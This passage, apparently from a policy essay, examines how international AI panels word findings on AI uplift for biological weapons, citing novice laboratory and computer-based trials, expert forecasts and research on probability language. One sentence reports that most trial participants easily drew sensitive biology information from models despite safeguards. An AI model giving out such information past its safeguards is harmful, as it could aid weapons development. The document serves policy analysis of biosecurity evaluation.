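Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence will systematically miss certain risks because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record. All three problems apply to biological weapons. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that everyone who asks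 for evidence today is mistaken or insincere. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating these people as a single camp.

Their more pointed accusation is that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the ties that five of its 17 authors had to technology companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI businesses. A note added later said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, although the argument about committal policies could still be right.

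Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food packaging. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

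They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of these goals in February 2025, and the United Kingdom met one, by having an AI institute. The UK therefore required companies to produce hardly any of the evidence, although it was paying for a report on the evidence dilemma.

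The two-year example supports their argument. The government can gain at most 0.8 without the study and 4.4 with it. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 3.6 for the study, almost as much as a year of the safeguard costs.

However, Casper and colleagues may underestimate the difficulties in biology. They call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is plausible for OpenAI but less so for a university group that develops a biological tool. They also defend rules that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of computing power. A specialised biological tool can be much cheaper to train than a leading chatbot, so a threshold designed for chatbots could miss it. A detailed risk assessment might also be an information hazard, although their proposal to publish redacted documents and give the full versions to the authorities would reduce that risk.

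By 2025 the two sides had moved closer together, at least on practical measures. After his veto, Newsom had asked three academics and policy experts for advice, and Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of the resulting California report. He and his colleagues wrote that evidence includes predictions, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, as well as harms that have already happened. They explained that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its science is more mature. They also recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are on the list of 15 goals. Later that year Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argued in the journal *Science* that policy should both use evidence and help produce it faster.

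The remaining dispute is over when to impose substantive restrictions, such as a ban on publishing the weights of certain biological tools. A broader definition of evidence makes such a ban easier to justify, since the government could rely on simulations and expert forecasts, but it does not specify how convincing the simulations and forecasts must be.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of forecasts. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they called estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. The same objection would apply to the 0.2 in the example. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommended that governments build resilience, the ability to cope with harm whatever its source, and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

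Resilience is attractive in biology because many of its measures, like disease surveillance, are useful anyway. If the safeguard in the example saved 5 a year in natural disease, it would pay for itself at either level of risk, so the government would not need to know the probability.

But resilience will not be enough in every case. New antiviral drugs take years to develop, so a government has to start before it knows whether it will need them, and no realistic amount of preparation would make a severe pandemic harmless. A government also can't avoid judging probabilities by refusing to state them. In the example, the first year of the safeguard is worthwhile if the probability of the higher risk is above about 18%, so a government that waits is acting as if the probability is lower than that.

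People on different sides of this dispute helped write the same international report. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Bengio and colleagues cite the paper by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell when they explain the dilemma. All of them could probably accept a sentence that warns against both acting too early and waiting too long, which may be partly why the wording doesn't specify which mistake is worse.

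### Whether the phrase helps a government decide

The phrase "evidence dilemma" is helpful to officials who think of waiting as neutral, because it presents doing nothing as a decision that can also be wrong. For this purpose the 2026 wording is better than the UN Panel's summary, because it warns against both acting too early and waiting too long.

Describing the "evidence dilemma" is much less helpful to a minister who already understands that acting early may be wasteful and waiting may be dangerous. That statement would be true whether AI added almost nothing to the biological threat or doubled it, and it doesn't distinguish cheap measures from costly ones. The word "dilemma" also suggests that there are only two options, when the best policy may be to act now in a way that is easy to reverse.

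*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes two related mistakes: dismissing harms because the data are incomplete, and overstating how certain the evidence is. These mistakes are about what officials believe, whereas the evidence dilemma is about what they do. A government can act on a 1% risk while openly saying that the event will probably never happen. If officials think they may act only on strong evidence, they will be tempted to exaggerate it whenever they want to act.

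The panels have a fair reason for not saying how much evidence is enough. The answer depends partly on what a society is willing to give up to avoid a disaster, which is not a scientific question, and neither panel may recommend policies. The UK government's January 2025 edition states that policymakers must choose the appropriate level of caution. But it also lists "sensible risk thresholds" for triggering safeguards among the questions on which researchers agree progress would help, so it does not treat the subject as purely political.

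A panel could give conditional answers without recommending anything. In the example, the safeguard is worth its cost in any year when the risk is above 1%. A panel could publish similar break-even figures for real measures, under several assumptions about the harm, and say whether the evidence puts the risk above or below each figure or doesn't settle the question. If the evidence doesn't settle it, a minister would at least know what the next study needed to establish.

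The panel could also report how easily a government could withdraw each measure, what it would lose by waiting a year, and when better evidence is likely to arrive. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention another study of whether AI helps novices, jointly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which had not yet reported the results. They do not give the study's size or say when the results are expected, so a minister who decides to wait for them cannot know how long that will take. If the results were due in three months, a government could reasonably wait for them before adopting a measure that would be hard to undo.

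## Revising the finding from one edition to the next

Bengio and colleagues published the February 2026 edition without the results of the novice study that the Frontier Model Forum had helped to fund, which came out later that month. Any yearly assessment of AI will miss some evidence, so a minister who compares two editions needs to know what evidence each group of writers could have seen and why they changed the wording.

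### Five versions of the finding

The two panels have made five main statements about AI and biological weapons. The UN quotations in the table come from the Panel's list of evidence gaps, and the others come from the opening of each edition's biology section.

| Published | On AI's help | Who might use it | Kind of help | Stated uncertainty | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim edition) | Systems "do not present a clear current threat" | Malicious actors | Finding information | Future threats are "hard to assess and rule out" | A few studies of access to information, none of laboratory work |
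| January 2025 | AI is "lowering some barriers" | Novices and experts | Plans, instructions and design | Real-world impact "remains unclear" | Mainly OpenAI's tests of its o1 model |
| October 2025 (First Key Update) | AI "could soon assist users" | Users, both novice and expert | Instructions and troubleshooting | Evidence is "limited and contested" | A virology test and developers' own tests |
| February 2026 | AI "can provide detailed information" | Mainly novices | Instructions, troubleshooting and operating specialised tools | "Substantial uncertainty" about risk in practice | The same tests, plus a trial by Anthropic |
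| July 2026 (UN) | AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" | Non-State actors | Developing and deploying agents | The extent of the risk and the conditions for it "remain poorly understood" | "Studies", none of them cited |

The wording became more tentative during 2025. In January the writers stated that AI was already lowering some barriers. Nine months later, after models had done better on harder tests, the Key Update said only that AI "could soon" help.

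Some of the changes followed new evidence, while others came from a new scope, new authors or a new format. Bengio and colleagues include a short "Updates" passage in each section on a risk, describing what has happened in the world since the previous edition. The passage does not explain why they dropped or replaced a sentence, so readers have to work that out from the evidence each edition cites.

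### January 2025: a new model and a wider scope

In May 2024 the writers had little evidence to work from. A review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), summarises the best-known studies of that period. In a study of 100 people, OpenAI compared those using GPT-4 with those using only the internet and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. RAND, a US research institute, had teams plan attacks with or without AI and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

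*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, reports that RAND's study had only 15 teams. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A study that small could easily miss a real effect. The interim edition's phrase "do not present a clear current threat" therefore described the published evidence fairly, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that there was no threat.

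OpenAI's tests of o1, a model released in September 2024, did the most to change the text. Evaluators rated o1's plans above those of PhD experts 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. Accuracy at finding errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%.

This new evidence justified firmer wording about what a model could write, but it was not evidence of uplift, because nobody tried to carry out the instructions. OpenAI also had not assessed whether o1 was useful to novices, as the January report acknowledged. The report's summary nevertheless stated that AI was lowering barriers "for both novices and experts", although the evidence for novices was considerably thinner.

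Part of the change came from a wider scope. The interim edition left out chemical weapons because there was too little research on them, and the January edition put them in the same sentence as biological weapons. As a result, a reader cannot tell how much of the "growing evidence" in January was about biology.

The January edition defined a novice as typically someone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant discipline, which includes a recent biology graduate. The biology section of the February 2026 edition does not define the term, although its main finding is about novices, so the two editions may not be describing the same people.

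### October 2025: stronger results, weaker wording

The main new result in the First Key Update, which the UK government published, was that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a virology test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe how experts take tests of this kind. For each question, experts must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. They have 15 to 30 minutes per question and may look up anything, but may not ask a colleague or an AI system.

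The 94% figure is impressive because the questions cover practical problems in the experts' own specialities, and the answers draw on knowledge that virologists consider rare. But the test questions are already well posed and in technical language. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

The Key Update could also draw on the 2025 safety assessments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Despite all this evidence, it did not strengthen the January sentence, saying that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons". It explained that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and that significant debate remained about whether current systems would help realistic attackers.

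The same document makes a much stronger claim in the summary at the start of its chapter on risks, which states that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". This conflicts with "could soon", which implies that AI is not yet doing so. The short format is probably to blame. The summary covers biology and cyberattacks in one bullet point, and the verb seems to have been chosen to suit only cyberattacks, where there was already evidence of criminals using AI.

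New lead writers had also taken over since January, so some of the difference may be stylistic. Their phrase "limited and contested" improves on "remains unclear" in one respect, because it distinguishes thin evidence from disagreement.

### February 2026: the same evidence in more detail

Authorship explains very little of the next change. Clare and Prunkl led the writing of both the October Key Update and the February edition, and 14 of the 16 other people who wrote the Key Update also helped write the February edition. The evidence was also largely the same, since both documents rely on the virology test and the same three companies' assessments.

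The later edition differs mainly because the writers had more space. They used it to explain the companies' positions separately, describe the obstacles to research and discuss uplift studies, calling the evidence "mixed". They dropped the word "contested", although nothing suggests that the experts had come to agree.

The studies behind the word "mixed" were not very similar, so it does not mean that similar studies reached opposite results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2024 trial in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and found no significant uplift. In 2025, a laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, and another laboratory pilot with ten participants found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive.

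The study behind the phrase "substantial assistance" used newer models. Participants with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, and participants with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. According to the same comparison, Anthropic reported these as simple ratios. A minister would have learned more from these figures than from the word "substantial", and they suggest that the more capable model helped more. Saying so would have been as cautious as saying "mixed" and much easier to check against later trials.

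### Whether the UN's two statements fit together

The UN Panel states confidently that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, but it puts this statement in a list of subjects on which it says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

The statements are logically compatible because an attacker needs more than expertise. In an invented example, 10% of the people who want to make a weapon have the knowledge, 5% have the practical skill and 10% can get the materials. If these are independent, one person in 2,000 has all three. If AI raises the share with the knowledge to 40%, one in 500 does.

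The number of capable people has quadrupled, and if the three shares are independent, it would quadruple whatever the other two were. But without knowing those two shares, nobody could tell whether the result was one person in 500 or one in 500,000. The shares may not be independent, though. If most of the people who gain knowledge from AI could never get the materials, the number hardly changes. A panel can therefore be confident that AI lowers one barrier and have little idea how much this changes the total.

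The rest of the list supports this reading. In its entry on the environment, the Panel states that AI is increasing demand for energy and water, then adds that standardised measurement is lacking. That caveat clearly concerns only how much energy and water AI uses. The Panel's doubt about biology probably also concerns only the size of the risk.

It is harder to tell whether the confident half of the finding is true. "Progressively" describes a trend, which scores on written tests show, but laboratory results are much patchier. "Deploying" goes even further beyond the evidence. No researcher could responsibly test whether AI helps people release a biological agent, so that part of the claim must rest on inference.

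The Panel is less certain in two other places. Its executive summary uses the tentative "may allow", and a passage mostly about cyberattacks mentions only "potential assistance" to private actors with biological threats. The United Nations report therefore expresses three levels of confidence. The firmest statement has no citation, while the passage on "potential assistance" has one.

The Panel could have avoided the problem by separating knowledge from practical success. For example, it could have written, "Tests show that AI can supply knowledge that used to require training. We do not know how much more often untrained people succeed in the laboratory as a result." By July 2026, it could also have cited two new studies of novices.

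### What the 2026 novice studies found

The larger study is almost certainly the one Bengio and colleagues were expecting, since the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025. One of the researchers explained in an essay for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that models had begun to beat biologists on written tests, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use them to do laboratory work.

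*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomized trial of 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use AI.

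The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five harmless tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory. The AI models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

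The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that AI would more than double that number, and the people who tried to predict the result assumed the same. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

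| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, which is no meaningful difference. Both groups did far worse than forecast. The experts who made the forecast overestimated both the novices and the AI, which is a reason to doubt the suggestion that panels should fill gaps in the evidence by surveying experts.

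AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each of the stages that the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

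The low success rates made the trial much less informative than its size suggests. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial's main measure, raising the completion rate from about 7% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that AI was no help.

The tasks were also easier than a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they attempted each task separately, and the researchers had simplified the DNA assembly. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks and could use newer models.

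Zhang and colleagues got a very different result from tasks done entirely on computers. Their 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with scores from experts using the internet, novices with AI beat the experts.

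This study also had weaknesses. The ten participants without a scientific background alternated between AI and no AI in a fixed order, some participants had previously worked on evaluating AI models, and a few found test questions online. But these problems probably don't explain such a large effect. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

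Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so people may get more out of AI as they learn to use it. Hong and colleagues offer some evidence against this. In the cell culture task, participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading a description.

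### How the studies would change the wording

The two studies would let Bengio and colleagues replace "mixed" with something more specific. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the obvious conclusion, that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. An updated finding could read:

In the largest laboratory trial so far, 5% of novices with AI and 7% of those without it completed a set of harmless tasks. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles the completion rate. In a separate study of computer-based biology problems, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Both studies used models from 2025.

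This invented version is barely longer than the existing passage and contains nothing that would help an attacker. It would replace the remark that "larger studies are needed to confirm these results", because a larger study has since been done and did not confirm them for laboratory work.

The passage on practical barriers would change too. In February the panel could only report that "some experts argue" that these barriers remain significant. It could now add that more than nine in ten novices failed even when given equipment and materials. But more than half of the internet-only group managed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. Some of the skills the panel calls tacit knowledge may therefore be easier to pick up than biologists assumed, with or without AI.

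A further weakness of the statement that developers "could not exclude the possibility" of helping novices is that the largest experiment on the question gives no reason to change it. A trial that might miss a doubling cannot rule out meaningful help, and a company would still have to test its own newer model.

The UN Panel would have more to revise. It could keep "lowering the expertise threshold" for knowledge and computer work, but would have to add that the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect on completion. Neither study supports the word "deploying".

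### Evidence from later in 2026

By the end of the year there were signs that the laboratory result might not last. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

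This matters because the trial's result has two main explanations. If beginners failed because they lacked practical skill, better advice might not help them much. If they failed because the advice was wrong, repeating the trial with current models could give a different result. Hong and colleagues noticed many wrong answers about DNA assembly, so wrong advice probably explains at least part of the failure.

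The UK AI Security Institute's plasmid tests, which EconoTimes reported in October, had shown that correct advice on one step is still far from a finished product. But in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, leading models matched or beat experts on tasks that combine biology and software. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. A beginner with such a robot would need less manual skill, but obtaining the robot would be another obstacle.

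Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on beginners' lack of laboratory experience. They base this on about 60 years of collective experience rather than on an experiment. They work at SecureBio, whose staff helped to write the virology test, the study by Zhang and colleagues and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. A panel that cites all of these should state that they come partly from the same organisation.

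Developers have also published new evidence. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices planned how to make a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The company compared its model with Kimi K3, an existing model, instead of with the internet alone. This is a reasonable way to judge how much one more release adds to the danger, but a model that helps no more than Kimi K3 could still help much more than the internet alone. If panels cite trials with different baselines, they will need to name the baseline each time. Reflection acknowledges that its result was not statistically significant, and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

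In September, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons. These cases show what the scientists asked for, but not how much the answers helped them. They do involve scientists, however, whereas the panels' evidence is mostly about novices. The 2026 trials cannot settle the debate over whether AI helps novices or experts more, because neither tested AI with experts.

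### What the delay cost

The International AI Safety Report has come out one to three months after its evidence cutoff. Writing on the January 2025 edition ended in late 2024, and the February 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025. That is quick for a document with more than 100 contributors. Most of the delay occurs before a panel sees the evidence and after the panel publishes.

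Participants in Active Site's trial finished on 22 August 2025, more than three months before the cut-off, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, informally reviewed the February edition, as did Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting, two of Zhang's co-authors. The panel's writers therefore had contact with people who knew about the work, but a panel that summarises published research could hardly cite results that were not yet public.

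If the next full edition also appears early in the year, it will come out about a year after the two studies and about 18 months after the last laboratory session. Until then, officials who rely on the February text will read that the newest uplift study found substantial help, without learning that a much larger one found no significant effect in the laboratory. They also won't learn of the fourfold improvement on computer-based tasks. Adding the missing evidence would make the finding more reassuring about laboratory work and more worrying about all the steps before it.

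The UN Panel had less excuse, because both studies had been public for more than four months when it published its report, and the report discusses cybersecurity tests from April 2026. The panel's first thematic brief was about AI agents, and its next annual report is not due until May 2027.

Faster trials would help panels revise the finding. GovAI's essay *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a randomised controlled trial (RCT) about every six months and suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, not money. Panels could also use Key Updates to correct a single finding in a paragraph instead of issuing a new edition.

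Quick corrections can also mislead. A panel that issued a correction in March 2026 would have told governments that AI had made no significant difference in the laboratory, but by November there was reason to think that this result was partly due to wrong advice from older models. The correction would still have been worth making if the panel had named the models in the trial and said that newer ones might do better.

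## Judging whether the wording is too vague

Unless a panel names the models, the task and the comparison group in its finding, nobody can be sure whether a better study contradicts it and the panel should correct it. But cautious wording is often reasonable when the evidence is weak, so readers need a way to distinguish it from wording that is too vague to test.

### Four questions for any finding

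A reader can ask the following questions about any finding without knowing any biology:

1. Who would do what, over what period, and compared with what?
2. What event or study would show that the sentence is false?
3. Would the authors have needed different words if the risk were ten times higher?
4. Are the authors unsure because nobody knows, because they disagree, or because somebody is withholding information?

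The quickest question to answer is usually whether the wording would still be true if the risk were ten times higher. For example, "Smoking may harm some people's health" would be true whether smoking killed one in 20 smokers or half of them, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to quit.

The table applies the questions to one sentence from each panel. Bengio and colleagues wrote that major developers had added stronger safeguards to some of their new models "after being unable to exclude the possibility" that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The Panel wrote in the United Nations report that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

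| | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novices, undefined | Non-State actors, whatever their skill |
| Task | Creating biological weapons | Developing and deploying bioengineered agents |
| Baseline | None | An unspecified earlier time |
| Period | "Recent" models | None |
| What would show it false | Evidence that the companies had ruled out the possibility, or had added no safeguards | Trials showing that people need as much expertise as before, or a good measurement of the risk |
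| Different words at ten times the risk? | Probably not | No |
| Reason for the doubt | Not in the sentence, though a nearby box lists several | Ignorance, with no mention of disagreement or secrecy |

The UN Panel's sentence is easier to test, because its first half is a claim about the world rather than about what companies did. Neither sentence has a clear baseline, and a minister could not use either to tell a small risk from one ten times larger.

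Sometimes a panel cannot tell whether a risk is small or large. It could then write, "We cannot tell whether AI leaves the risk almost unchanged or multiplies it by ten." This is specific about how little the panel knows, and a good study could prove it wrong. "Poorly understood" could describe the same situation, but it could also mean that the panel's members are fairly sure the risk has doubled and are arguing about the details.

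Both panels can write sentences that pass most of the test. For example, Bengio and colleagues' statement that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards would have to change if the true share were 30%. But that statement is about the tools, and the wording is much vaguer when the panels describe the danger.

Vaguely worded findings are also easy to drop when someone shortens a report. The UN Panel wrote in its executive summary that novices may be able to misuse AI in six fields, including "biotechnology". UN News (2026) kept the sentence in its summary of the report but gave only fraud and disinformation as examples. The Panel had not indicated that misuse in biotechnology could cause far more deaths than misuse in the other fields, so an editor had little reason to keep it.

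### How people read probability words

Psychologists have tested how well readers understand official words for probability. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers recruited at the University of Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 climate report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's authors had in mind.

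The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first saw only the sentences. The second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The third saw the IPCC's numerical range printed beside each probability word, and the fourth saw a narrower range.

The next table shows how many people in the first two groups gave a range that lay entirely within the official one.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Words only | Words and a table of definitions |
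|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict standard. Someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would fail it despite understanding the phrase fairly well. But many of the errors were large. A quarter of the volunteers interpreted "very likely" in one sentence as a probability below 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

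The results for "very unlikely" matter most for biological weapons. About half the people in each of these two groups gave a range entirely above 10%, so even the table of definitions did not help. In a later note to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) reported that the public consistently reads such phrases as closer to 50% than intended. A panel that called an attack "very unlikely" might therefore alarm people more than it meant to.

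Printing the numbers beside the words helped readers interpret them correctly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a later study by Budescu's group in which 40% of interpretations matched the guidelines when the sentence included the numerical range, compared with 27% when readers had to follow a link to a table. Readers followed the link only about one time in eight. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the improvement was largest for the most extreme words, where the numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations.

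Wintle and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how much the range each reader gave for a probability word overlapped with the official range. For example, if a reader answers 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets after the word. Giving the range in a linked table or a pop-up note helped much less.

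If the AI panels adopt a scale like the IPCC's, they should print the probability range in every sentence that uses it. A definition in an appendix would mostly help the report's writers. The European Food Safety Authority uses a version of the IPCC's scale, and its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers consistently criticise using probability words alone.

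These experiments tested members of the public, and a minister with scientific advisers may do better. They also tested words such as "likely", whereas the AI panels mostly write "may", "could" and "possibility", which are probably harder to interpret. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies which found that different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of 52 expressions meant, with the notable exception of "possible".

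How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is more common or its consequences are more severe. An AI-assisted biological attack would be very rare and very severe, so it is hard to predict whether readers would overestimate or underestimate the intended probability.

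Language is a further problem for international panels. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites a study of accounting standards in which German accountants read probability expressions as significantly lower than American accountants did. Two governments could therefore accept the same sentence but take different estimates from it. A number in brackets would be much less likely to change meaning in translation.

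### Critics who want opposite changes

Some critics think official assessments understate the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They object to poor benchmarks and to the assumption that beginners will fail because they lack tacit knowledge. Their counterexample is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb.

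Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering a virus. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. This conclusion goes much further than "could not exclude the possibility", but the evidence for it is limited. They held the conversations themselves, so they showed what the models could explain to people able to ask the right questions and check the answers. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed, but not how many others tried and failed, and his work was in chemistry.

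*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) examined the early studies and found little evidence that AI adds much to the risk. In one exercise, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The exercise had no internet-only group for comparison, so it could show that the students found worrying information but not that they needed AI to find it. RAND's study of 45 people did have a comparison group and found no significant difference. Peppin and colleagues also point out that access to knowledge is only one part of what an attacker needs.

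The best later support for Peppin and colleagues' position is the 2026 laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI but was too small to rule out a doubling. They were right that the evidence was thin in 2024, but this does not show that the risk is still small.

Both groups of critics could accept the sentence saying that companies could not exclude the possibility. Brent and McKelvey could read it as an understated admission of danger, while Peppin and colleagues could read it as an admission that nobody has shown any danger. The panel may have avoided an argument with this wording, but a minister who consulted both groups would find that they disagree about nearly everything that matters.

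In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the UN Panel's language. In 2019, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The UN Panel instead describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither the people who build them nor where their objectives come from. Salvaggio argues that the Panel apparently meant to be neutral but made a political choice, because governments that adopt this description may overlook developers' responsibility.

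Salvaggio does not discuss biological weapons, but the criticism applies to the UN Panel's sentence about them. "AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" makes the change sound like a natural process. "Developers have released models that reduce the expertise needed" would be just as factual, and would remind a minister that somebody decided to release each model and could have added safeguards or withheld it. Bengio and colleagues do better here because their sentence describes what developers did.

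The UN Panel does consider the role of developers. In a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval, the Panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. But that passage is about persuasion and manipulation, and the Panel did not take the same approach to biology.

One way to separate complaints about wording from complaints about evidence is to ask which would remain if researchers had perfect data. Salvaggio's would, because the Panel could still describe the data without mentioning developers. The Panel could fix that without any new research. But most of what Brent and McKelvey want, such as better benchmarks, would require new tests rather than new wording, and only better studies could settle Peppin and colleagues' doubts about the early ones.

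The four questions can show that a sentence is vague, but not that it is wrong. "AI tripled novices' success rate in 2025, compared with the internet alone" would pass most of the test even if it came from a badly run trial.

### The case for leaving the numbers out

Panels have good reasons to be wary of more precise wording. Numbers can suggest more knowledge than anyone has, details can help an attacker, and a vague text may win wider support.

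Wintle and colleagues note that many organisations prefer words to numbers to avoid false precision. A 2025 survey shows how serious this concern is. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The forecasts were for 2028, and participants also considered how AI capabilities and safeguards would change the risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

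The median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% assuming AI reached several levels of capability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase is more relevant to AI policy than the 0.3%, which includes dangers unrelated to AI.

A panel that printed only "0.3%" would mislead its readers about how much the experts agreed. In a follow-up survey by the same institute, Parry and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters a similar question about outbreaks in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the lower probability would mean an average of five deaths a year and the higher one 1,000.

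The forecasters' definition of "human-caused" also included laboratory accidents, so even a perfect answer to this question would not be an estimate of the risk of a biological attack, let alone one that used AI.

Another reason to distrust the figures is that the same people overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. People who make such large errors about an experiment already under way are unlikely to predict an epidemic several years away accurately.

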